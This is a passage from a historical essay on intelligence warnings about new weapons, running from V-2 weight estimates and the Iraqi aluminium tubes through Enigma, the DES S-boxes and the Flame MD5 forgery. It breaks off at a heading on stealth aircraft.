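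Aerial photographs showed heavy construction at Peenemünde in 1942, but analysts who reviewed them in April 1943 found no decisive evidence of rockets. In June, new photographs showed objects about 38 feet long that looked like rockets. British officials could now estimate the weapon's size, but they were badly wrong about its weight.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
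|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | Army staff paper | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| May 1943 | Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the inquiry | 70 | Up to 10 |
| 26 June 1943 | Air Scientific Intelligence | 40–80 | None given |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 | 2–8 |
| Summer 1944 | Jones | 12 | 1 |
| Actual V-2 | | Nearly 13 | Just under 1 |

The error came from an assumption about the fuel. The rockets British experts knew burned cordite, a solid explosive, inside a steel case. As Jones explains in *The Scientific Intelligencer*, the whole case had to withstand the pressure of the burning gases, so it weighed as much as the cordite. On that basis, a rocket about 45 feet long and nearly 6 feet across would weigh about 80 tons. The arithmetic was sound, because 40 tons of steel and 40 tons of cordite would take up about 30 cubic metres, and a cylinder with the rocket's dimensions holds about 36. A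 rocket that heavy would be pointless without a warhead of about 10 tons.

The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps fed both into a combustion chamber, so the rest of the rocket could be light, and fuel and oxygen made up about 9 of its 13 tons. The basic science was public. The American inventor Robert Goddard had launched a rocket that burned petrol and liquid oxygen in 1926, and he published a paper on liquid fuels in 1936. A German prisoner had told the British that the fuel was alcohol, but other prisoners gave different accounts.

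The same assumption led some officials to fear a monstrous weapon and others to deny that any weapon existed. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell and a minister, was the leading sceptic. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, he held that liquid fuel was unmanageable and that a solid-fuelled rocket of the required range would be impractically large. At a meeting of the Defence Committee on 29 June 1943, he argued that the Germans had left the rockets in the open at Peenemünde as a hoax, perhaps to hide a flying bomb. He was partly right, because the Germans were testing a flying bomb, the V-1, there.

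Sandys answered that a hoax would invite the British to bomb Peenemünde, which would make no sense if the station was valuable. Jones had evidence of its value. A clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent the experimental stations a circular about petrol coupons, apparently listing them in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above stations that the British already knew to be important. This was good evidence against deception, since the clerk could hardly have expected the British to read the circular. The committee decided to bomb Peenemünde. It did not need to know the rocket's true weight, because the station was worth attacking whether the rocket weighed 12 tons or 80.

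The rocket's weight remained in dispute for another year. In June 1944 a test rocket came down in Sweden, and engineers who saw the fragments reported that one fuel appeared to lubricate its own pump. Jones's section remembered from elementary textbooks that machines for liquefying gases worked this way, and concluded that the fuel was liquid oxygen. It then used this conclusion to test its hundreds of reports about the rocket, many of them bogus. Only five mentioned liquid oxygen, and all five gave remarkably low weights.

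In his 1947 lecture, Jones contrasted his estimate of 12 tons with the experts' 80. He did not mention that his own section had once been nearly as wrong. Its report of 26 June 1943, excerpted in GHDI's *Miracle Weapons* (1943), gave an estimate of 40 to 80 tons.

### What the V-weapon warning achieved

On the night of 17 August 1943 the RAF sent 597 aircraft to Peenemünde and lost 40 of them. The raid killed 735 people, most of them forced labourers. Afterwards the Germans moved production underground and most test launches to occupied Poland. Jones thought the raid and its consequences delayed the Germans by several months. The official history lists other causes of delay, including a failed production plan, the accidental destruction of a factory in Hamburg, and rockets that broke up before reaching the target. It's hard to say how much of the delay came from the raid.

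The warning was more useful against the flying bomb. By the end of 1943 the British knew its performance in detail and asked the United States for new radar, gun-aiming equipment and fuses. The American chiefs of staff suspected a German deception and sent a Princeton mathematician, H. P. Robertson, to examine the evidence. According to Jones in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, Robertson accepted it within an hour. The equipment was barely ready even with seven or eight months' notice, but guns, fighters and balloons destroyed nearly 4,000 flying bombs.

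None of this could stop a V-2 in flight, since it travelled too fast for guns or fighters. Its launch sites were also hard to find. On 26 August 1943 Sandys (1943) still expected railways to serve them, but troops could launch the real rocket from a simple platform. The first V-2s hit London in September 1944, and the campaign killed about 2,750 people in Britain. With an accurate account of the weapon, the government could still estimate how many shelters and evacuation trains it might need.

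### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb. He had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a Soviet bomb. In 1943 the authorities recalled him from the front, according to a profile by Scientific Russia.

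The silence was a strong indicator because physicists had been publishing so much. Fission was the most exciting subject in physics in 1939 and 1940, and researchers in such an active field rarely stop publishing without an outside cause. Scientists in many fields had moved to military work, which could explain some of the gap but not why nuclear papers in particular had vanished. Flerov was also right about the cause. American physicists were withholding their results, and *Physical Review* printed the papers on the discovery of plutonium only after the war (APS News, 2024).

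The lack of any American response to the Soviet discovery was harder to interpret. The bookseller Ptak quotes a claim that it helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb, but he notes that Stalin's pact with Hitler had also given Americans a reason to ignore Soviet colleagues.

Soviet spies had also reported the British and American work soon after the German invasion of June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. Flerov's letter may have added weight to their reports, but the Soviet project would probably have gone ahead without it. The missing papers also did not show how far the West had got, and the CIA's analysts had the same difficulty with Soviet silence a few years later.

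### Recovery after first use

Defenders who fail to foresee a weapon may still learn to counter it. On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said with Soviet-made Styx missiles, killing 47 of its crew. This was the first time a navy had lost a ship to missiles fired from another vessel. Israel knew that Egypt had the Styx, but the *Eilat* had only guns for defence.

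The Styx finds its target with a small radar in its nose. Israeli engineers developed jammers to confuse this radar and launchers for chaff, the same sort of foil the British had dropped over Hamburg, so that the missile would steer towards a false echo. Israeli boats needed these defences because the Styx had about twice the range of their own Gabriel missile, so they would come under fire before they could shoot back. In the war of October 1973, Egypt and Syria fired about 50 Styx missiles without hitting any Israeli missile boats, and the Israeli boats sank several Egyptian and Syrian ones.

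Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer, makes the general case for relying on recovery in his book *On Flexibility* (2011). Its opening chapter, *Prediction and Intelligence*, argues that military planners depend too much on predicting the next war. They have to forecast technology, politics and the enemy's choices years ahead, but the enemy reacts to what they build, which changes what they are trying to predict. Finkel cites Thomas Schelling, an American strategist, who wrote that the Soviets should have realised in 1957 that their own programmes would largely determine what weapons they needed in the mid-1960s.

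Better intelligence would not eliminate surprise. Finkel cites a statistical study of 93 strategic attacks between 1914 and 1973, in which attackers who used deception very often achieved surprise, but many others achieved it without deception. His remedy is an army that can recover from surprise because it has varied weapons and doctrines, commanders free to improvise, and a quick way to spread lessons from the front.

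The Israeli navy's recovery supports Finkel only in part. The navy adapted very well, but it had ordered missile boats from a French shipyard before the *Eilat* sank, because its planners had predicted that such boats would matter. Its engineers also had to work out how the Styx's radar behaved before they could deceive it. Flexibility helped the navy use predictions and technical intelligence but did not replace them.

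*Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (Tracy, 2026) compares what Western officials and analysts expected of four Russian weapons with what happened when Russia used them in Ukraine. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had told the Senate in 2020 that there was no defence against hypersonic missiles, which fly and manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Russia first fired one, the Kinzhal, in March 2022. In May 2023 Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal with a type of Patriot interceptor dating from the late 1990s. Ukraine has since reportedly stopped about a quarter of the Kinzhals it tried to intercept, and slightly more than a third of the Tsirkons, another type of hypersonic missile.

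Reactions to the glide bombs Tracy describes followed the opposite course. Russia fitted old bombs with cheap wings and satellite guidance, which let them glide about 70 kilometres. Analysts first took this as a sign of desperation, but the bombs proved so destructive and hard to intercept that NATO held a competition to find countermeasures. The fourth weapon, the Oreshnik ballistic missile, caused alarm when Russia fired it at Dnipro in November 2024, but analysts soon described it as old technology in a new arrangement. Tracy concludes that people quickly come to treat new weapons as normal, and that technological surprise is therefore "remarkably short-lived".

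The evidence supports this conclusion about opinion better than one about defence, because Tracy studied how officials and experts talked. They can stop being surprised by a weapon long before anyone can defend against it. Ukraine had understood the glide bombs for years and still had little success against them. Even the Kinzhal, which disappointed its admirers, got past most attempts to intercept it. The study also covers only four weapons in one war, and Tracy accepts that nuclear weapons did not become normal in this way.

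Both arguments also depend on the defender surviving the first attack. The *Eilat* was one ship, and Israel had six years to prepare for the next naval war. Ukraine is a large country with allies who could send it Patriots. But Finkel's own examples include the Egyptian air force, which Israel destroyed in the opening hours of the Six-Day War of June 1967. Egypt rebuilt its forces and surprised Israel in 1973, but it had no time to learn anything useful during the 1967 war. Flexibility is therefore a poor policy against a weapon whose first use might be decisive, though it is a good one when the initial damage is limited.

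### What the successful warnings had in common

In the British cases, Jones had several kinds of evidence that were unlikely to share an error. Prisoners, intercepted messages and wrecked aircraft all pointed to the beams, and the Germans would have had to falsify all of them consistently to mislead him. Jones later described intelligence as a contest in which the defender opens as many channels as possible, hoping the adversary will fail to block one. Flerov had only one kind of evidence, and the Soviet authorities had spies to confirm it.

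Clues that agreed could still lead to a wrong conclusion, however. Jones's section wrongly concluded that the V-1 ran on hydrogen peroxide and a permanganate, two chemicals that had to be kept apart. Each launching site had a fuel store divided into two parts, which was the right size to fuel 20 bombs for the flight to London, and the Germans had posted men trained to handle these chemicals to the V-1 regiment. In fact, the chemicals powered the launching catapult, and the bombs arrived already filled with ordinary fuel. The section had assumed that the Germans fuelled the bombs at the site, and each new clue seemed to fit because of that assumption.

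A physical hypothesis is more useful when it predicts something the defender can check. Jones could predict the beam's location and frequency, and an aircrew could look for it there. Analysts could not use the Bitterfeld calcium to check in this way when the Soviet bomb would be ready.

The successful warnings also reached people with the power to act. Churchill heard Jones in person, and his support kept the search flights going when officials wanted to cancel them. The defender needed the means to act as well. Jones recalled that until 1941 British intelligence often knew German plans in advance, but according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society paper, British forces were too weak to use the knowledge.

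In all three cases the defender also had enough science to understand the evidence. Flerov was an expert on fission, and Jones could recognise liquid oxygen from a textbook. Jones thought the most dangerous situation was when the enemy had built a weapon that one's own experts had tried and failed to build, because an intelligence officer would then have to overcome their disbelief. British experts did disbelieve in a light long-range rocket, but any of them could have looked up the published principles.

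## Alarms about weapons that did not exist

American physicists feared a German atomic bomb that did not exist, the opposite of the mistake British experts made when they doubted a rocket that Germany was really building. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned Vannevar Bush that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. Compton assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew, writing that "we dare not discount their knowledge". Houghton quotes the letter in his doctoral dissertation.

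### The German atomic bomb

The dates came from the American timetable. The chemist Harold Urey reasoned that the Germans had started a year earlier and that an American plant for separating uranium would take two years to build, so a German plant might be running by the summer of 1943. The CIA later estimated the date of the Soviet bomb in much the same way, but it added three years for Soviet difficulties, whereas Urey had assumed a German head start. Mirror-imaging can therefore make an estimate too early as easily as too late.

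Bush looked for evidence of a step that any bomb program would have to take. Plants that make bomb material need a great deal of electricity and cooling water, so he searched data on German infrastructure for signs of them. He found no new power station large enough to supply one. This proved little, because Germany had power to spare and a secret plant could have drawn on the existing grid. In December 1942 Bush told the government that he had almost no real information and that Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

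By then the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme. The historian Mark Walker insists in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that this research was still a nuclear weapons programme. The Allies had correctly concluded that a programme existed, but they were wrong about its scale and pace. A British spy, Paul Rosbaud, may have reported the German decision at the time, but the conference abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* calls the evidence for this thin.

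From late 1943 General Groves sent the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists, behind the advancing Allied armies to find out what the Germans had done. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, two Italian physicists whom the mission reached thought a German bomb would take at least ten years, but they had no inside knowledge. The physical evidence was more alarming. In September 1944 a manager at a Belgian mining company told Alsos that Germany had bought less than a ton per month of refined uranium before the war, but had taken more than 1,000 tons since June 1940, or about 20 tons per month. An analyst who trusted the evidence from the Bitterfeld calcium would have had good reason to trust this too.

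The Allies were also alarmed by a stock of thorium that Auer, a German company that processed uranium, wanted for toothpaste. A reactor can turn thorium into a form of uranium that works in a bomb, so when Alsos learned that Auer had shipped a huge French stock of it to Germany, this suggested that German research was further advanced than the Allies had thought. The Allies captured Auer's chemist near the border with papers showing that he had recently visited Hechingen, a town rumoured to be a centre of atomic research. He said he had been visiting his mother. ORAU's *Alsos and the Nazi Thorium* (1996), adapted from a memoir by the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, confirms that his mother lived there. Some of Germany's atomic physicists lived there too. Auer's managers were interested in toothpaste because they expected to lose business when the war ended. Radium toothpaste had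 already been on sale, and the company held a patent for a thorium version.

Analysts can compare a sinister explanation only with the innocent ones they think of. A survey of existing industries, like the one for calcium, might well have missed a toothpaste that nobody had yet made.

Alsos entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found letters between German physicists. They were ordinary gossip between colleagues, but a physicist could tell from them how little the Germans had achieved. Goudsmit concluded that Germany did not have a bomb and was unlikely to build one soon. The capture of German laboratories and scientists in 1945 confirmed his conclusion.

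The alarm had led the Allies to mount three commando raids and send 140 bombers against a Norwegian plant that made heavy water. In the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, Joshua Rovner argues that the burden of such operations was marginal compared with the danger of missing a Nazi bomb. That is reasonable for the raids, but the alarm also had a much larger consequence. Timothy McDonnell notes in the same roundtable that fear of Germany drove the American bomb project, which continued at the same pace after Alsos had removed the reason for it.

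### The missile gap

After Sputnik, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States. Successive National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies, show how large the error was.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
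| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in place |
| Actual number in 1961 | 4 |

The forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had based it largely on what Soviet industry could build, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. But the first Soviet missile was enormous, slow to fuel and expensive to base, so his government built very few and waited for a better one. Handel's rule of planning for an enemy's capabilities rather than his intentions gives a poor forecast when the enemy chooses not to use his capacity.

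American satellites settled the matter. They first returned film in August 1960 and within about a year had photographed most of the areas where analysts expected to find launch sites. The missile needed large sites with rail connections, so the absence of such sites from the photographs was strong evidence, unlike the absence of Bush's power station.

John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and as president he expanded the American missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had other reasons for the expansion, so it's hard to say how many of the missiles were built because of the false alarm.

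### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. It obtained samples when officials overseas seized a shipment. Iraq could have used the tubes as the bodies of small artillery rockets or made them into rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

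The CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Most agencies regarded the tubes as "compelling evidence" that the programme had restarted. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991 and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets.

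Most of the evidence for rockets was available before the war. Some of it appears in the Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note written a month before the estimate. A commission appointed by President George W. Bush gave a fuller account afterwards (WMD Commission 2005, *Case Study: Iraq*).

| Feature | As rocket bodies | As centrifuge rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Same as in Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, and common in other countries' rockets | Usable |
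| Dimensions | Same as the Nasser 81, including wall thickness | Too narrow to work efficiently, and probably too thick |
| Quantity | Iraq had declared more than 66,000 such tubes in 1996 | Enough for 100,000–150,000 machines, more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run |
| Precision | Seemed higher than rockets needed | Lower than centrifuges usually need |
| Anodised (oxide-coated) surface | Standard practice | Unnecessary and possibly a problem |
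| Reported tests | Pressure tests, as for rocket motors | Makers would normally run spin tests |

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in centrifuges, but this showed only that the nuclear explanation was possible. The analysts also needed to ask how likely each kind of programme was to order these tubes. The order was stronger evidence for a rocket programme, because one that already used tubes of exactly this size would naturally order more, while a centrifuge programme could have chosen a better size. Before 1991 Iraq had built a prototype centrifuge with four or five times the capacity of one made from these tubes, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year.

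Other evidence pointed the same way. The estimate cited a "high" price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was important, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version. A centrifuge plant would also have needed hundreds of thousands of other specialised parts. Iraq was trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, which have many uses, but the department's experts saw no sign of orders on that scale, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

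The rocket explanation lost partly because the government's rocket experts rejected it. Analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought the walls were too thick for a rocket. They did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. Their opinion made the CIA more confident. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

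An earlier mistake also influenced the analysts. In November 1990 American agencies thought Iraq would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered a much larger programme that Iraq had hidden. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, argues that analysts overcorrected, assuming Iraqi deception when they should have tested for it. When Iraq truthfully said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a "cover story". Analysts who took an admission as proof of a nuclear programme and a denial as proof of deception could not have found any evidence against their theory.

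The Energy Department's analysts weakened their own case by accepting that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They relied on other purchases, the movements of scientists, and reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to be based on forged documents. One of them later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the main conclusion. According to Brookings, the Energy Department's experts were effectively shut out of the process.

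The rocket explanation did not account for why Iraq wanted such precise tubes from abroad. Iraq had made earlier rockets from less precise tubes, and just before the war it was accepting cruder ones from local factories. Investigators later learned of a reason that an outside analyst could hardly have guessed. The rockets were inaccurate, and the engineers feared a demanding boss and had no time to find the cause, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help.

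UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, which gave the agencies a chance to check their theory about the tubes. Jervis notes that the inspectors saw the tubes being used in rockets, but American and British intelligence did not reassess their views. Jones's beam theory had passed a similar check in 1940.

Jervis thinks Bush would have gone to war even with better intelligence, although he would have found it harder to win over sceptics. He also argues that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. This is persuasive for the nuclear programme as a whole, because Iraq could have bought tubes for rockets and still had centrifuges elsewhere. But the commission makes a good case that analysts should have got the tubes right, since they could have looked up the dimensions.

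### Spain's study of threats that did not materialise

C. Wes Spain, in a chapter of Davis and Nacht's *Strategic Latency* (2018), asks why shoulder-fired missile attacks on airliners and biological attacks by terrorists had done much less harm than expected, after decades of expert warnings. Both weapons exist, unlike the German bomb. The doubtful part of the warnings was that terrorists would use them to kill hundreds or thousands of people.

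According to State Department figures that Spain cites, shoulder-fired missiles had hit 40 civilian aircraft since 1975, causing about 28 crashes and more than 800 deaths. He finds only two successful biological attacks by non-state groups or individuals since the Second World War. In 1984 a cult in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant food, making 751 people ill but killing no one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and injured 17.

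Spain puts much of the blame on incentives. Analysts who fail to warn of an attack face obvious criticism, but they can explain away a warning that comes to nothing. They also advance by writing reports that senior officials read, and officials seldom read about threats that are probably minor. These habits do harm. During the Clinton administration, a senior intelligence official complained that emergency exercises always rehearsed a chemical or biological attack and never a conventional one. In 2015, after years of official warnings about cyber attack, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel records of 21.5 million people from one of its agencies.

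His other explanation is that technical analysts work out what a weapon could do, then assume that someone will want it and manage to use it. But to shoot down an airliner, a group must choose a missile over a bomb, find one that works, train someone to fire it and get that person close to an airport. Biological weapons demand even more skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with scientists among its members, failed in all ten of its biological attacks.

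The missile figures support only part of Spain's argument. About 70 per cent of the aircraft hit crashed, so analysts were right that the weapon was deadly, but they were wrong about how often people would use it and against which aircraft, since the crashes killed fewer than 30 people each on average. The biological record is also too short to rule out a rare mass-casualty attack. If such an attack had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of going 70 years without one would still be about even.

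Defenders of the warnings can reply that governments listened and prevented the attacks. Spain accepts that government action made shoulder-fired missiles harder to obtain and use, but argues that this cannot fully explain why the attacks that did happen caused so little harm. That argument only partly answers the defenders, because prevention may stop the most capable attackers and leave the clumsy ones.

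Failed attempts would provide better evidence. If prevention explains the low toll, police and intelligence files should contain many serious plots that officials broke up, and attacks should be more common where controls are weak. If the threat was exaggerated, the files should contain few serious plots, and groups that nobody interfered with should have given up or failed on their own. Aum Shinrikyo fits the second pattern, since the Japanese authorities largely left it alone. Captured documents and interviews with former members could show why other groups lost interest.

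Some of the evidence investigators found in Iraq after 2003 suggests that prevention had worked. Jervis writes that Saddam Hussein apparently realised in the 1990s that he could not build serious weapons programmes under sanctions and inspections. Earlier warnings had helped bring about those controls, but analysts failed to notice that the controls were working.

### Counting both kinds of error

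A monitoring system needs to record both missed threats and false alarms. A government that counts only missed threats will reward its analysts for constant alarm, and would find no fault with the mistaken 2002 reports of Iraqi weapons. Counting only false alarms would excuse the CIA for expecting Stalin's first bomb years too late. The record should also include the harm each error did, because one false alarm may lead to a wasted bombing raid and another to an unnecessary war.

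Analysts went from underestimating Iraq's weapons programs in 1990 to overestimating them in 2002, but better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. The satellites that disproved the missile gap would also have found the missiles if they had existed. The CIA could have checked the Italian rocket's dimensions in 2002 without becoming more likely to miss a real centrifuge plant.

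## Cases in which the adversary had better science

British rocket experts and the CIA could have looked up the facts they missed, but German cipher experts had a harder problem. In December 1932 Polish mathematicians found a way to read Enigma, the machine that protected most of Germany's secret military radio traffic. The British and Americans later read it on a vast scale. The Germans did not work out how to read it themselves until 1944.

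### Enigma

Enigma scrambled each letter with rotors that turned as the operator typed and a plugboard that swapped letters in pairs. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, the manufacturer promoted the machine as statistically secure, with over 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. On the version that swapped ten pairs, the plugboard alone had about 150 million million arrangements, far too many for an attacker to try. The Allies avoided that search with a British machine called the bombe, which started from a guess at part of a message and ran through the rotor positions, discarding those that no plugboard wiring could reconcile with the guess. The army machine's rotors had only about a million starting arrangements (60 ways of choosing and ordering three rotors out of five, times 17,576 positions).

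The Germans had strong evidence from the start of the war that their cipher machine had been broken. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret history released by the US National Security Agency (NSA), they found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers after conquering Poland in 1939. Other papers showed that two mathematics students from Poznań had been paid exceptionally large salaries, which suggested that they had done something valuable. But the mathematicians who had broken the machine had escaped, and the Polish officers the Germans questioned were too senior to know how the break worked.

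German experts then re-examined the machine and found the weakness the Poles had used. Operators chose a three-letter setting for each message and sent it twice in cipher at the beginning, so an attacker knew that the first and fourth letters concealed the same letter. The Germans concluded that exploiting this would take either a special machine or a very long run on punched-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed "so great a task", but the Poles had built such a machine. In 1940 the Germans changed the procedure and increased the plugboard from six pairs to ten. Neither change stopped the bombe, which relied on guesses about a message's text.

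The Germans received more evidence of Allied codebreaking during the war. A prisoner in North Africa told them that the British and Americans had a very large "park" of punched-card machines. Nobody followed up this report, which Meyer suspects was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. In early August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every meeting of German submarines at sea. That month, an agent in Washington reported that the Allies were reading the submarines' orders. The German navy left the matter unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason.

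These explanations were plausible. Allied radar and radio direction-finding had improved greatly, and the British usually sent an aircraft to "discover" a target before they attacked it. German officials had used similar explanations for years. They blamed loose talk and secret agents when the British sank the battleship *Bismarck* in 1941, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a book review in Times Higher Education. Radar explains how a patrol aircraft spots a nearby submarine, but not why the aircraft flew to that part of the ocean. Even if patrols had a 50 per cent chance of stumbling on each of these meetings, they would have found five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

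The Germans did not always trust Enigma. In late 1942 the air force's chief signal officer called it "only 50 percent secure" and banned the sending of operational orders by radio. The navy conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read its ciphers for a short time in 1943, but thought this required captured or betrayed keys. In 1944 it asked a young lieutenant named Frowein to study the machine's security. Within months he showed that an attacker who correctly guessed 50 letters of a message could recover the key. Meyer concludes that the Germans were by then behaving as if they knew about the codebreaking. This behavior is not conclusive evidence, because armies also tighten security as a routine precaution. After the war, senior German cryptographers, who had reputations to protect, still insisted that Enigma was unbreakable.

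The Germans could have defeated Allied codebreaking without understanding how it worked. A rotor with adjustable notches was ready for production in February 1943 and might have ended the codebreaking, but officials postponed it because they still considered Enigma secure. The Germans also moved some of their most secret messages to a cipher teleprinter that they trusted completely, but the Allies were reading those messages too. The British reluctantly changed their naval codes when they learned in 1942 and 1943 that Germany was reading them.

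Poor communication made things worse. An army cryptanalyst withheld the captured Polish papers from a rival bureau because of bad feeling between them, and the navy apparently never heard about the Polish success.

### The tables in the DES cipher

In the 1970s, outside cryptographers had a different kind of clue. They could examine a whole cipher, but not the reasons for its design. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) after a bank asked for a way to protect cash machines, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The cipher scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, eight tables called S-boxes each turn six binary digits (bits) into four.

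In September 1976, 42 people from government, industry and universities met to look for weaknesses in the cipher. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977), in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, record that participants noticed the cipher's tables did not look random. The designer agreed, and said random entries would have been insecure. He added that some design rules, which IBM had worked out independently, matched rules the government had classified, so his team had agreed to keep them secret. One participant found no weakness in the tables but thought similar patterns might hide a trapdoor, a secret way for the designers to break the cipher. Most of the others accepted that the tables made the cipher stronger.

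Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reasons for the design. He had been one of the designers, and by 1974 his team knew of an attack that outsiders later named differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target's machine encipher pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. In each round the machine combines the secret key with both messages, but the key cancels out when the two are compared, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. For a given input difference, a DES table has 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so in a perfectly even table each output difference would come from two pairs. In one of the tables, a certain input difference produces the same output difference for eight of the 32 pairs, which lets the attacker predict the result a quarter of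 the time.

The designers limited the chance of predicting a difference through any one table to a quarter. Other rules forced a difference to pass through at least 1.6 tables per round on average, or about 19 tables over the 12 rounds that the attacker has to predict. If the tables behave independently, the whole prediction has at most about a 1 in 270 billion chance of succeeding. The best differential attack that Coppersmith describes needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, some 450 times fewer than the number of possible keys, but the attacker would have to get the target's machine to encipher them all.

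The academic cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the method in 1988, and papers on it appeared in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes an attack that could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack was faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but DES itself has 16. This narrow failure supports Coppersmith's account, which otherwise depends heavily on a designer defending his own work.

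Outsiders in 1976 could have inferred more than they did. They argued over whether the tables concealed a strength or a trapdoor, but either explanation implied that the designers knew something about attacking ciphers that was not in the open literature. The tables also contained clues to that knowledge. Researchers later reverse-engineered several of the design rules from them. One rule concerned differences, and required that changing a single input bit change at least two output bits. Coppersmith says that after talks with the NSA his team kept the rules secret because they would have revealed the attack.

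The odd tables were good evidence that an unknown method existed, but they do not seem to have led to its discovery. Biham and Shamir say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL, a weaker Japanese cipher, prompted the first version of their attack. They learned of IBM's earlier work only shortly before their book went to the publisher.

### Flame

In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. Signatures of this kind apply to a short fingerprint of a file, here computed with MD5, a hash function that reduces any file to 128 bits. If an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. Flame's makers got a Microsoft licensing system to sign a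 harmless-looking certificate, then transferred the signature to a malicious one.

Defenders already knew this was possible. Researchers had produced the first MD5 collision in 2004. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues published a more powerful attack, in which the two files can begin with any text the attacker likes. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 but had overlooked the licensing system.

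No one has found the harmless certificate, but in *Counter-cryptanalysis* Stevens showed how to detect the forgery from the malicious one alone. His program has a list of the small differences between paired files that workable attacks use. It applies each difference to the suspicious file, reconstructs part of the missing file, and checks whether the calculations for the two files end in the same value. A file that wasn't forged would pass this check by chance about once in 10^36 tries. A version Stevens had written in 2008 detected the forgery in Flame's certificate in 0.03 seconds. It also showed that the attack was an unpublished variant.

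The program caught an unfamiliar attack because Flame's makers had used the same differences as the first public collision. These differences were effectively a necessary step, at least in the attacks researchers knew about. Stevens does not guarantee that his list of differences is complete, and an attack using others could have escaped detection.

At the time, Stevens's employer, the Amsterdam research centre CWI, quoted him as saying that the variant had required "world-class cryptanalysis". He later revised this opinion. *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, which he wrote with Fillinger, reconstructs most of the attack and finds considerable expertise but no sign of superior techniques. Their closest reconstruction needs about 27 times as much computation as the attack that Stevens and others published in 2009, but a university group could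 still manage the roughly 40,000 hours it would take on one processor core.

The certificate was valid from February 2010, and Stevens guesses that work on the attack began between 2007 and 2009. Flame's makers, reportedly the American and Israeli governments, may have been slightly ahead of public research briefly, or not ahead at all. They might have held back better methods, but Fillinger and Stevens see no reason for them to have done so, since nobody outside knew then that a single certificate could expose an attack. Flame is therefore weak evidence of superior science. Defenders missed it for at least two years because they had forgotten about an old system.

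### Stealth aircraft

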